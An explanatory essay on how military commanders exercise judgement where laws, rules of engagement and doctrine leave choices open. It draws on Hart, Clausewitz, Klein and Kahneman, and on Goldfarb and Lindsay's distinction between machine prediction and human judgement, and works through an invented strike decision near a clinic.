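# Human judgement in military decisions that rules do not settle

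## When do military rules stop giving an answer?

Military commanders work under several sets of rules. International law limits whom and what they may attack, their governments often narrow those limits further, and their superiors tell them what to achieve. These rules settle many questions, such as whether to shoot a prisoner. But they often leave two or more lawful options open, and someone then has to choose, usually quickly and with incomplete information. This choice requires judgement, which means deciding what matters, how much it matters, and what to do when no rule gives the answer.

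Armed forces now use software that sorts intelligence, estimates probabilities and proposes targets. This has given new importance to old questions about what the person contributes, whether a machine could contribute it instead, and who is responsible for the result. These questions arise only where the rules leave a decision open, so it helps to know what the rules are and how this happens.

### The layers of rules

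The outermost layer is the law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. It binds both states and individual soldiers. Among other things, it forbids attacks on civilians and, under the rule of proportionality, attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

*US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes rules of engagement as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise anything it forbids. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide by officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, notes that some governments accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law would. The reasons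 are often political. A government may want to sway world opinion or avoid pushing an opponent into firing in self-defence, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter from a handbook for US military lawyers. American forces have a permanent set, the Standing Rules of Engagement. Each regional headquarters derives its own orders from it, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security.

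Governments can also weaken the safeguards around these rules. Human Rights Watch accuses the US Defense Department of doing so deliberately under Secretary Pete Hegseth, who removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Neither step changes the law, but a commander with fewer lawyers and specialists to consult has to work out more of what it requires alone.

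Doctrine is the body of principle that an armed force teaches about how to fight. NATO defines it as authoritative but requiring judgement in application. Orders assign the task, such as taking a hill or watching a road until dawn. They usually come with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end. Superiors write it so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. A lieutenant ordered to seize a bridge who finds it already destroyed can go back to the intent (get the brigade across the river by nightfall) and look for a ford.

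### When no rule covers the case

Suppose a platoon is guarding a bridge when looters start carrying the generator out of a hospital next door. The platoon's rules of engagement cover attacks on soldiers and on the bridge, but the people who wrote them didn't think about other people's property.

Whether commanders may take an action that the rules do not mention depends on who wrote the rules. Under Cole and colleagues' restrictive reading, commanders must assume that they have no authority for such an action beyond self-defence. The American default is closer to the opposite. Under the scheme in *Rules of Engagement*, certain weapons and tactics need approval from the president, the defense secretary or a regional commander. Otherwise, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, to accomplish the mission until someone restricts them.

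Under either default, the platoon leader still has to decide what to do. Under the restrictive reading, the platoon may not use force against the looters, but its leader has to decide whether to shout at them, stand in the doorway, radio for new rules or stay on the bridge. Under the American default, the platoon may use reasonable force for its mission, but its leader has to work out whether a hospital's electricity is part of that mission.

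Even clearly worded permissions leave the same kind of gap, because a rule that permits a strike is not an instruction to carry it out. Cole and colleagues acknowledge this. They exclude tactical instructions from rules of engagement and describe the tactical use of approved rules as "a matter of command judgment".

### When the words are vague

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that some vagueness is unavoidable in any general rule. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but leaves unclear whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars are allowed. He distinguished a "core of settled meaning" from a "penumbra of debatable cases" in a 1958 passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*.

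Hart later developed the idea, which he called open texture, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rules of interpretation reduce the number of doubtful cases but cannot remove them, because those rules also use general words that need interpreting. In a doubtful case, whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the case resembles the plain ones closely enough in the respects that matter, and that decision is in effect a choice, though it need not be arbitrary.

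Better drafting would not solve this problem, which Hart attributes to more than language. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances ("relative ignorance of fact"), so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee ("relative indeterminacy of aim"). The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but they never decided whether quiet mattered more than a child's use of an electric toy car. Someone has to decide that when a child brings one to the park.

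Soldiers face the same difficulty with "hostile intent". US forces may use force in self-defence against anyone who demonstrates it. The standing rules define it as the threat of imminent use of force, where "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Soldiers who see a man on a roof watching a patrol through binoculars while talking on a phone may agree about what he is doing and still disagree about whether it is an imminent threat. It can also be unclear what counts as a "military objective". After Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres, experts writing for Just Security examined the legal questions raised, including the two states' justifications for treating such places as military objectives.

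Lon Fuller, the American legal theorist who opposed Hart in the 1958 debate, held that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the ban on vehicles in the park was meant for it. If Fuller is right, even plain cases need someone to check that the literal reading serves the rule's purpose. Hart also accepted that rules need judgement, but only at the edges.

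Lawmakers also choose vague words on purpose. A speed limit is a rule. Lawmakers weighed safety against convenience when they set it, and a camera can detect a breach. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which leaves the weighing to the driver, and a court may correct the result afterwards. For Hart, firm rules suit conduct such as killing, where one feature nearly always outweighs the rest, while standards suit conduct whose circumstances vary too much to settle the balance in advance.

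Proportionality is a standard that sets no number for "excessive" harm, so an officer has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage in each case. Armed forces sometimes add a numerical threshold, called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A strike expected to cause more civilian casualties than this needs approval from a higher level. The threshold is quick to apply and easy to check, but an attack can fall below it and still be excessive if the target has little military value. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, warns that such numerical considerations often overshadow humanitarian ones, and that the speed and scale of targeting software may make this worse.

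### When rules conflict

In 2005 the multinational division in Baghdad let each coalition force adopt its own tighter rules. Conflicts between these sets of rules were to be handled on "a case-by-case basis", according to a leaked order reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*.

A multinational patrol might see gunmen open fire on shopkeepers. Half the soldiers come from a country that lets them use deadly force to protect local civilians, and the other half from a country whose law does not. The officer in charge has to decide who goes forward and what the others do in the meantime.

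Lawyers have ways to resolve conflicts between rules. One is the maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one, which *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* gives as the reason for treating the law of war as the controlling law in armed conflict. Another is to ask a higher authority. When US and multinational rules on self-defence seem inconsistent, American units report the problem through their own chain of command and follow the US rules until they have an answer. These methods work when one rule is more specific than the other, or when a higher authority has time to reply. They do not help a captain whose colonel has ordered her both to hold a crossroads and to keep a road open for refugees, and who has too few soldiers to do both.

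### When the facts are missing

A rule can be clear and still not settle a case. Soldiers know they must not attack civilians. But a person digging beside a road at night may be a farmer clearing a ditch or a fighter burying a bomb, and knowing the rule does not help a soldier tell which.

In a 2023 announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense said that commanders should presume that people and objects have protected status unless the available information indicates otherwise, and should assess that information in good faith. This presumption gives commanders a starting point, but it does not determine how long they should keep looking for information when delay is also harmful.

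Some missing facts are also harder to deal with than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the outcome is unknown but its probability can be measured, from uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for a probability. Later writers call the latter deep uncertainty. Gunners face risk, because they cannot tell exactly where the next shell will land but know from test firings how widely shells scatter. Whether a strike on a particular town will turn its elders against the government is uncertain in Knight's sense. There are too few comparable towns to work out a frequency, so a staff officer who puts the probability at 30 per cent is guessing.

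A commander who has a measured probability can use it directly in a calculation. Without one, it may make more sense to ask which outcomes would be intolerable and which choices the unit could still reverse an hour later.

### What decision support systems do

A decision support system is software that sorts information, nominates targets or proposes courses of action for a person to accept or reject. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three functions: describing a situation by filtering and flagging information, predicting something such as enemy movement, and recommending an action. One system may perform some or all of these.

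Early AI systems, from the 1970s, relied on elaborate decision trees written by hand, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. The company Primer, for instance, markets a program that picks Russian speech out of recordings, translates it and summarises it. Israel's Lavender, which outsiders know mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Both types can make the same mistake and be equally inaccurate, but a mistake in a list of targets can lead much more directly to a death.

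Supporters of decision support systems have humanitarian as well as military reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that these systems may help avoid or reduce civilian harm, provided people design and use them appropriately.

Under the Pentagon's definition, which Sari (2026) quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. If such a weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on the output.

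Decision support systems also have a wider range of military uses than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while support systems can be used in all four, although in mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought their use in setting goals was more an aspiration than a reality. The same system can sometimes be either technology, depending on its mode. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

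Blanchard and Bruun list among the known limits of AI a tendency to fail in environments unlike those it was designed for. A percentage from one of these systems may therefore be a fair measure of risk on one front and little better than a guess on another, though it will look just as precise.

### A decision comes out of a staff process

An essay for E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions are "process outputs", rather than one commander's yes or no at a single moment, as discussions of military software tend to picture them. The US Army's Military Decision-Making Process, for example, starts with receiving and analysing the mission, then moves to developing, testing and comparing courses of action. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the orders.

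Part of that work is preparing choices in advance. Planners mark "decision points", the places and times where they expect the commander to face a key decision. They then draw up a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet, that links possible events to possible responses. This saves time during the operation, but some scholars of command fear that it can also make commanders inflexible.

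Several people have therefore exercised judgement before the commander does. One chose which events to put in the matrix, and another decided which sources to trust. If the staff use software, the people who built it have also exercised judgement, and they may never have met the unit. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers and developers can fix general types of target long before an operation begins, and that a program that ranks targets by priority influences which ones its user looks at. A commander can reject every option on the screen, but it is much harder to choose one that the staff or the software left out.

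### A building beside a clinic

An invented case brings these difficulties together. A commander is looking at a building next to a clinic, and knows the following:

- the building may hold an enemy command post, and the decision support system puts the probability at 85 per cent;
- between 2 and 12 civilians may be nearby;
- the target may move in ten minutes;
- the rules of engagement permit a strike but do not require one.

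The rule against attacking civilian objects is clear, but whether it protects this building depends on a fact that nobody has confirmed. The strike must also be proportionate, and it might be excessive if it kills twelve people but not if it kills two. The rules of engagement permit the strike, which removes one obstacle but is not a reason to go ahead.

The commander would like to know how the enemy will behave if it loses the post and how the town will behave if it loses the clinic, but both are deeply uncertain and no figure on the screen shows either. The figures also depend on choices people made earlier. Engineers chose the data behind the 85 per cent, and an analyst decided whether "nearby" included the patients inside the clinic.

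The rules of engagement allow the commander to strike now, use some of the ten minutes to look more closely, or let the target go.

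## How do commanders decide when doctrine gives no answer?

The commander looking at the building beside the clinic has three permitted options and no rule for choosing between them. Armies have long treated this sort of choice as a skill that varies from person to person and can improve with practice. Psychologists have since studied how the skill works and when it fails.

### Clausewitz on genius

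Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account in *On War* (1832). He thought that theory could educate a commander's mind but could not tell the commander what to do. One reason is that war is directed at "an animate object that reacts" (quoted in Johnson, 2022, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*), so a commander cannot calculate what an enemy will do the way an engineer calculates how a beam will behave.

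Clausewitz called the ability to cope when doctrine gives no answer "genius", by which he meant a combination of intellect and temperament more than a single rare gift. The intellectual part is *coup d'œil*, French for a glance. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes his definition of it as "the quick recognition of a truth that the mind would ordinarily miss". Commanders also need determination, because they have to act on what they see while still in doubt.

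Clausewitz held that talent operates outside the rules. He meant principles of how to fight, such as where to place a reserve, not the laws of war. If a gifted commander wins by ignoring such a principle, he thought, theorists should explain why that worked instead of insisting on the principle.

Commanders who ignore doctrine look like geniuses if they win and reckless if they lose, but the winners and losers may have felt equally sure beforehand.

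### Mission command

An army cannot rely on one gifted general, because people of much lower rank make most of the decisions. Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. It dates back to the Prussian reforms of the 19th century. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes the practice largely to new technology, which made armies so spread out and fast-moving that generals could no longer direct a battle from the centre.

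The American fighter pilot and military theorist John Boyd compared the arrangement to a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to do it.

Suppose a company has orders to attack a village from the east at dawn, so that enemy reinforcements cannot use the road through it. During the night the enemy abandons the village and sends the reinforcements along a track to the north. The company commander could follow the plan and capture an empty village, or follow the intent of her orders by blocking the track and telling her battalion what she has done. She may not decide that the reinforcements no longer matter, because that decision is her superior's, and she must still follow her rules of engagement.

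The usual recent example of mission command is Ukraine's defence in the first months of the Russian invasion of 2022. Ukrainian and foreign observers credited it for Ukraine's tactical superiority over a Russian army that relied on detailed instructions from above. They may be right, but the two armies also differed in morale, preparation and knowledge of the ground, so comparing them does not show how much command style mattered.

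Armies also disagree about how much decision-making to delegate. Some writers describe mission command as central planning with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that this definition makes the idea meaningless, because even the Russian system leaves execution to subordinates. Under its stricter definition, the centre sets only the intent.

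### What commanders say they do

In *What Military Commanders do and how they do it* (2022), Søren Sjøgren, a Danish major and researcher, asked 30 serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers how they understood command. They described a clear division of labour, in which the staff runs a structured planning process and the commander makes the key decisions within it. They valued both the process and the doctrine behind it, but also saw a need for surprise, creativity and risk.

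Sjøgren argues that a staff left to itself becomes mechanical, because it pursues control and the best solution on paper. An enemy can often work out the same solution. If the staff calculates that one river crossing is best, the enemy has probably reached the same conclusion, and a commander may do better to choose a worse but unguarded crossing.

He concludes that commanders make such decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. In his account, judgement includes knowing where doctrine and procedure stop being useful. Discretion and intuition have their ordinary meanings. Discretion is the freedom to choose that comes with authority, and intuition is sensing the answer before knowing the reasons for it.

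Interviews like these show how commanders see their work, but not whether their decisions were better than the staff's would have been. Commanders also have an interest in believing that command matters. Sjøgren's fieldwork gives his argument some support. He followed a NATO division, with about 400 staff officers at its headquarters, through a year of training. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *The last refuge of the unimaginative*, he reports that routines and even PowerPoint templates pushed the staff towards a mechanical use of doctrine, and that commanders played a key part whenever the headquarters departed from it.

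Sjøgren's *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2023) draws on a year of fieldwork and 33 interviews. During that year, he never saw a staff officer consult written doctrine. Officers carried doctrine in their heads and disagreed about how closely to follow it. One general told him that a tank commander must attack through a forest in single file if the situation demands it. Sjøgren asked whether the general had ever seen anyone order this. The general had not, because exercises follow scripts that leave no room for it.

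### Klein's recognition-primed decision model

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of fire crews made good decisions with no time to compare options. They expected a commander to weigh up two possibilities at most. In fact the commanders usually thought of only one. Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) summarise in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. It has four steps:

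1. The commander notices cues and recognises the situation as a familiar type, drawing on patterns learned over many years.
2. Recognition brings a plausible action to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place and looks for what would go wrong.
4. If nothing does, the commander acts. If there is a fault, the commander adjusts the plan, or drops it for the next most plausible one and imagines that instead.

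A patrol leader under fire from a tree line might think at once of a ditch on the left that leads round behind the enemy. She pictures her soldiers moving along it and realises that the last fifty metres are open ground, so she adds smoke to the plan. She pictures it again, decides it will work and gives the order without asking whether it is the best possible plan.

The first two steps are fast and automatic, and the third takes deliberate effort. This sequence differs greatly from the staff's comparison of several courses of action. Researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and other fields. Thunholm, writing on tactical planning, also reports that experienced commanders decide by recognition and mental simulation, which is not what planning manuals prescribe.

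Some manuals have changed accordingly. In October 2024 the Australian Defence Force issued new doctrine with two planning processes, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. One is a deliberate process for a staff. The other is for immediate decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre describes it as rapid, intuitive and based on pattern matching. Commanders develop and analyse courses of action only if no suitable response comes to mind.

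The people who most need this skill often have the least of it, which the Marine Corps Association's *Intuitive Decisionmaking* calls an irony of the approach. A sergeant in combat may have to decide on the spot scores of times, with far less experience to draw on than a general, who rarely has to do so.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman made his name by showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein made his by studying experts whose intuition goes right. They spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed, and found that they mostly did not. Both accepted that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, no more mysterious than a child's ability to tell a dog from a cat. It can develop only under two conditions:

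- the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can notice and what happens next;
- the person has had long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A feeling of confidence is not on the list, because people feel sure when the information they have fits together, even if it is sparse and of poor quality.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as activities that are uncertain but regular enough to learn. The best moves improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. But warfare includes many tasks, and they think professionals usually have real expertise in some parts of their work and not in others. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters, and poor performance among intelligence analysts and people who select personnel.

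An artillery observer meets both conditions, since he sees within about a minute where each shell lands and how far off the last correction was. A patrol leader who has walked the same road for months may learn which signs come before an ambush, though she gets no clear feedback on the days she turns back. An officer who predicts how an enemy government will respond to losing a city may wait a year to find out, and by then many other things will have influenced the response. Philip Tetlock spent many years studying experts who made long-term political forecasts of this kind, and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

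Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a commander who strikes houses that feel hostile, and whose unit records every dead man as a fighter, will learn to trust his instincts even when they are wrong.

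Peacetime makes this harder, because soldiers seldom practise their profession for real. In *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine*, Sjøgren warns that exercises reflect how their planners imagine a future war. They may therefore confirm doctrine when they ought to test it, as French exercises did before the Second World War. An officer who does well in many exercises can develop intuitions that work in exercises but may not hold in war.

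Another limit of feedback is that it can improve a commander's sense of the facts much more directly than it can improve the weighing of one consideration against another. If the commander strikes the building beside the clinic, troops may later establish whether it held a command post and how many civilians died, but these findings will not show whether that number was excessive. To get better at weighing such considerations, a commander depends on argument and criticism from other people.

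### Bias, fatigue and inconsistency

In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them and became convinced that he knew how each would perform, eventually even in combat. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. To his surprise, he remained just as convinced about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

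People also often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this inconsistency makes judgements less accurate. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

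A review of 136 studies compared the judgements of professionals with those of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Most of these studies came from medicine and clinical psychology, so the results do not apply directly to military command.

Kahneman and Klein also reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at judging, because people find strong cues when feedback is good. Algorithms do better where cues are weak, because they use them consistently, and in highly predictable settings, where a person's attention eventually lapses. But an algorithm needs the right variables, a measurable result, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. An army can meet these requirements when predicting which trucks will break down, but it will struggle to do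 so when predicting how an opponent will respond to a new kind of attack.

Irrelevant numbers can distort estimates too. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 then estimate a much higher price than people who start from $30,000, and they deny that the first number affected them. A careless early guess at civilian casualties could similarly distort a planning staff's later estimates.

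As an operation goes on, commanders usually begin to leave out important guidance because of fatigue, lost sleep and shortened timelines, according to a 2023 handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned.

These weaknesses are the best argument for the staff procedures that Sjøgren's commanders found predictable. Alon, a former head of joint doctrine in the Israeli military, quotes the Winograd Commission, which investigated Israel's conduct of the 2006 war in Lebanon. The commission defended orderly process as a protection against emotion, impulse and "unfounded intuition". Kahneman and Klein suggest a lighter procedure called a premortem, in which the team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member takes two minutes to write down why. This makes it easier for a junior officer to voice doubts about a colonel's plan.

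### Could software strengthen a commander's intuition?

If human judgement is skilled but unreliable, software might support it without replacing it. Supporters of this idea propose three kinds of help for senior commanders, including those who advise governments on whether to go to war.

Technology could help commanders decide in three ways. First, a system could combine data on terrain, weather, forces and civilians, and rank possible courses of action, so that a commander short of time has fewer to consider. Second, it could improve the commander's understanding of the situation, for instance with diagrams that show how its parts relate, or with predictions of how different manoeuvres might turn out. Third, a watch or ring could track a commander's sleep, heart rate and reaction time, and warn her when she is no longer fit to decide.

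The third proposal addresses a documented weakness without affecting the military decision, but it requires intimate data and therefore consent. The first proposal, a ranking, is more ambitious than it sounds. According to Klein's model, experienced commanders seldom work from a list, so a ranking may interrupt their recognition of a situation more than it helps. The ranking also depends on how much weight its designers gave to civilian harm, speed and risk to the force.

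Supporters claim only that the benefits exist, and accept that these must be weighed against serious risks, such as people deferring to the machine and losing their own skills.

### Johnson's objection

James Johnson, a specialist in strategic studies, argues that AI cannot reliably or safely complement human command judgement, let alone replace it. He starts from Boyd's account of decision-making as a loop in which a person observes, orients, decides, acts and then observes the result. For Johnson the important step is orientation, where a person's culture, experience and understanding of events give meaning to what they observe. *Coup d'œil* also belongs to this step. Armed forces usually conclude from Boyd's account that they should go round the loop faster than the enemy. Johnson accepts that software can speed up observation, but without orientation a faster loop may only produce mistakes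 sooner.

Part of his argument is that machines learn from past data, and war, especially nuclear war, provides little that is relevant. Enemies also change their methods to defeat what the other side has learned. He argues that people can improvise and reason from a few odd facts to the most likely explanation.

Johnson's claims about what machines lack are open to challenge. He was writing in 2022 about narrow systems built for particular tasks, so his claims need checking against later, more general systems. The shortage of data is also a problem for people. No living officer has fought a nuclear war, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions nobody's intuition about one deserves much trust. Johnson concedes that human decisions in such circumstances are far from perfect, and says only that people have "a sporting chance".

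If machines predict and people judge, Johnson expects the boundary between the two roles to blur, because tired people under pressure defer to the output and because the system selects what they see. He also fears for mission command. Software may give junior leaders more technical and political decisions than they can handle, while generals with live pictures are tempted to direct platoons from hundreds of miles away.

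*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is more hopeful. It accepts Johnson's emphasis on orientation but argues that AI can help a commander recognise a situation quickly, and that armies that already delegate could use it to inform subordinates rather than supervise them. That depends on generals choosing not to interfere, which more accurate software would not make more likely. Johnson warns that if they do interfere, young officers will get too little practice making decisions before enemy jamming forces them to decide alone.

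## Can a machine supply judgement as well as prediction?

Johnson's fear that prediction and judgement will blur together assumes that they start out separate. The distinction comes from the economics of machine learning, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) applied it to armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They expect machines to do more of the predicting, and people to become more important because they do the judging.

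### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into four parts:

- data, meaning information about what is out there;
- prediction, which fills in missing information from the data;
- judgement, which settles what is valuable and desirable, or in their phrase "the specification of payoffs";
- action, which carries out the choice and produces new data.

A payoff measures how good or bad an outcome would be. In the case of the building beside the clinic, the drone footage is data and the 85 per cent is a prediction. It takes judgement to decide how much worse it would be to hit the wrong building than to let a real command post escape.

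Goldfarb and Lindsay place prediction at the "orient" step of Boyd's loop and judgement at the "decide" step, but Johnson thinks people contribute most at the orient step. The disagreement is partly about how much "orientation" covers. Recognising that a column of lorries is an army in retreat is a prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Realising that the retreat changes the purpose of one's own operation is closer to judgement, but both belong to orientation in Boyd's loop.

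Their main claim rests on an analogy with bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and more butter to go with it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, so armies will make more predictions, and someone has to decide whether each one is worth acting on. If a headquarters that used to assess five buildings a day now receives assessments of two hundred, its officers have far more decisions to make.

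Goldfarb and Lindsay find the same pattern in earlier military technology. Engines and long-range guns automated parts of the action, and digital networks later automated data collection, but each change moved human work elsewhere. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces hit more precisely, but choosing and coordinating the targets made command more complex. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to push such work down the ranks, so that a corporal may have to read a prediction, ask whether the data behind it are sound, and weigh the local politics before acting.

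They allow one large exception. If a commander can state exactly when each action should follow, a machine can apply that one act of judgement thousands of times. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment that a software developer could fix in advance. Treatment for diabetes or depression depends much more on the patient, so a doctor still has to choose it.

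Combining the state of the data with the difficulty of the judgement gives four cases:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon attacks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

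Automation is risky when data are sparse and the goal is clear, because the machine pursues the goal efficiently while acting on a bad prediction. When data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, people have to put a lot of effort into guiding and checking the software. In strategy and command, people have only a relative advantage over machines. Feedback there is slow and unclear, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions people may judge badly too.

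An enemy can also change where a task falls in the table. If software becomes good at finding command posts by their radio traffic, the enemy will start using motorcycle messengers, and the plentiful radio data will no longer be relevant. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack judgement as well, by spreading disinformation and dividing allies over the war's aims. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that war may lack both the good data and the clear judgement that make automated prediction useful. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives some reasons. Commercial AI improves through constant practice in markets governed by law, whereas wars are rare, unpredictable and anarchic.

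The argument from bread and butter shows that judgement becomes more valuable as long as only people can supply it. If machines could also supply it easily, the shortage would end. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020, when they could describe nearly every success of AI as a success of prediction. Language models, which can answer questions on almost any subject, have since become widely available, and they readily recommend one course of action over another. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, still holds that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment" in strategy, but the economic argument cannot establish whether he is right.

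### How values change the decision about the clinic

A textbook calculation shows how much the decision to strike depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the building is a command post, *W* the loss from wrongly striking a building that is not one, and *M* the loss from missing a real one. A correct choice has a loss of zero, so *M* must be the net loss from missing the post, after subtracting the harm that a correct strike would have done to people nearby.

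The expected cost of striking is (1 − *p*) × *W*, and the expected cost of holding fire is *p* × *M*. Striking is better when the first is smaller than the second, which is the same as saying:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose two commanders have the same footage of a building and the same prediction, an 85 per cent probability that it is a military target. One thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, which gives a threshold of 90 per cent, so she holds fire. The other thinks it is four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 80 per cent, so he strikes. Better sensors might raise the probability above 90 per cent, where the two would agree, but no sensor can show which of them has the better ratio.

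Commanders' choices can imply such a ratio even if the commanders do not have one in mind. A commander who would strike at 85 per cent but not at 75 per cent is acting as if a wrongful strike were between 3 and about 5.7 times as bad as a missed target.

The commander can also use some of the ten minutes to look more closely. Suppose another pass by the drone would settle the matter, and the only risk is that the post moves first. With the ratio at 4:1 and *M* set at 1, striking now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4, or 0.60. The expected loss from looking first is 0.85 multiplied by the chance that the post gets away, so looking first is better unless that chance is above about 70 per cent. With the ratio at 9:1, the commander would not strike yet anyway, so she loses nothing by looking.

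So far the 85 per cent has been taken as reliable. But suppose the system learned from data on another front, and the analysts will say only that *p* lies somewhere between 0.60 and 0.95. Let the ratio be 3:1, which puts the threshold at 0.75. There are at least three reasonable ways to decide:

- Take the midpoint of the range. This is 0.775, just above the threshold, so the commander strikes.
- Minimise the worst expected cost. For striking, the worst case is *p* = 0.60, with a cost of 0.40 × 3 = 1.2. For holding, it is *p* = 0.95, with a cost of 0.95. The commander holds fire.
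- Minimise the greatest regret, meaning the gap between the cost of a choice and the cost of the better choice at the same probability. For striking, the gap is at most 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. For holding, it is at most 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. The commander strikes.

The data give no reason to prefer any of these methods. Someone has to decide how cautious to be about a doubtful probability, which is a judgement in addition to *W* and *M*.

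The calculation illustrates how value choices enter a decision. It is not the legal test for an attack, and a strike that passes the threshold can still be unlawful.

### Values inside the prediction

The calculation also makes prediction and judgement look more separate than they are. It treats the probability as a plain fact, although people made value choices in producing that probability.

People make some of those choices when they label the examples from which a system learns to recognise command posts. They have to decide whether to include a house where a battalion commander sleeps, or a school cellar with one radio in it. If they apply the label broadly, the system will give the same building a higher probability of being a command post. How broadly they apply it depends partly on what they think is worth attacking.

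Setting a threshold also means deciding how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If a screen shows only buildings rated more than 80 per cent likely to be command posts, its designers have in effect adopted the 4:1 ratio, even if they never discussed it. A 50 per cent threshold gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, which may be reasonable for sorting photographs, but few people would defend it for choosing targets.

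Ranking goes further still, because the weights that designers give to civilian harm, speed and risk are judgements in the full sense.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept some of this. They say that planning mixes prediction with judgement, and that with any AI system it is an open question who makes the important judgements and when. Their division between prediction and judgement is still useful for asking that question, but it does not mark where the machine's part ends and the user's begins. Johnson fears that tired users will defer to the output, but labels, thresholds and rankings already blur the boundary during design.

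### The argument that judgement cannot be written down

In all these examples, people made the judgement and the machine applied it. According to an old argument, machines can never do more than that.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished knowing a rule from judging whether a particular case falls under it. Applying the rule by means of a second rule would also take judgement, and adding more rules would only repeat the problem. Hart later made the same point about rules of interpretation. At some point a person has to see that a rule fits without consulting another rule. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can exercise but cannot learn from instruction. He observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

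The British philosopher John McDowell made a related claim about morality in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that however carefully someone writes down a code for what a good person would do, following it mechanically will be clearly wrong in some cases. A good person can see this without having a better code to consult.

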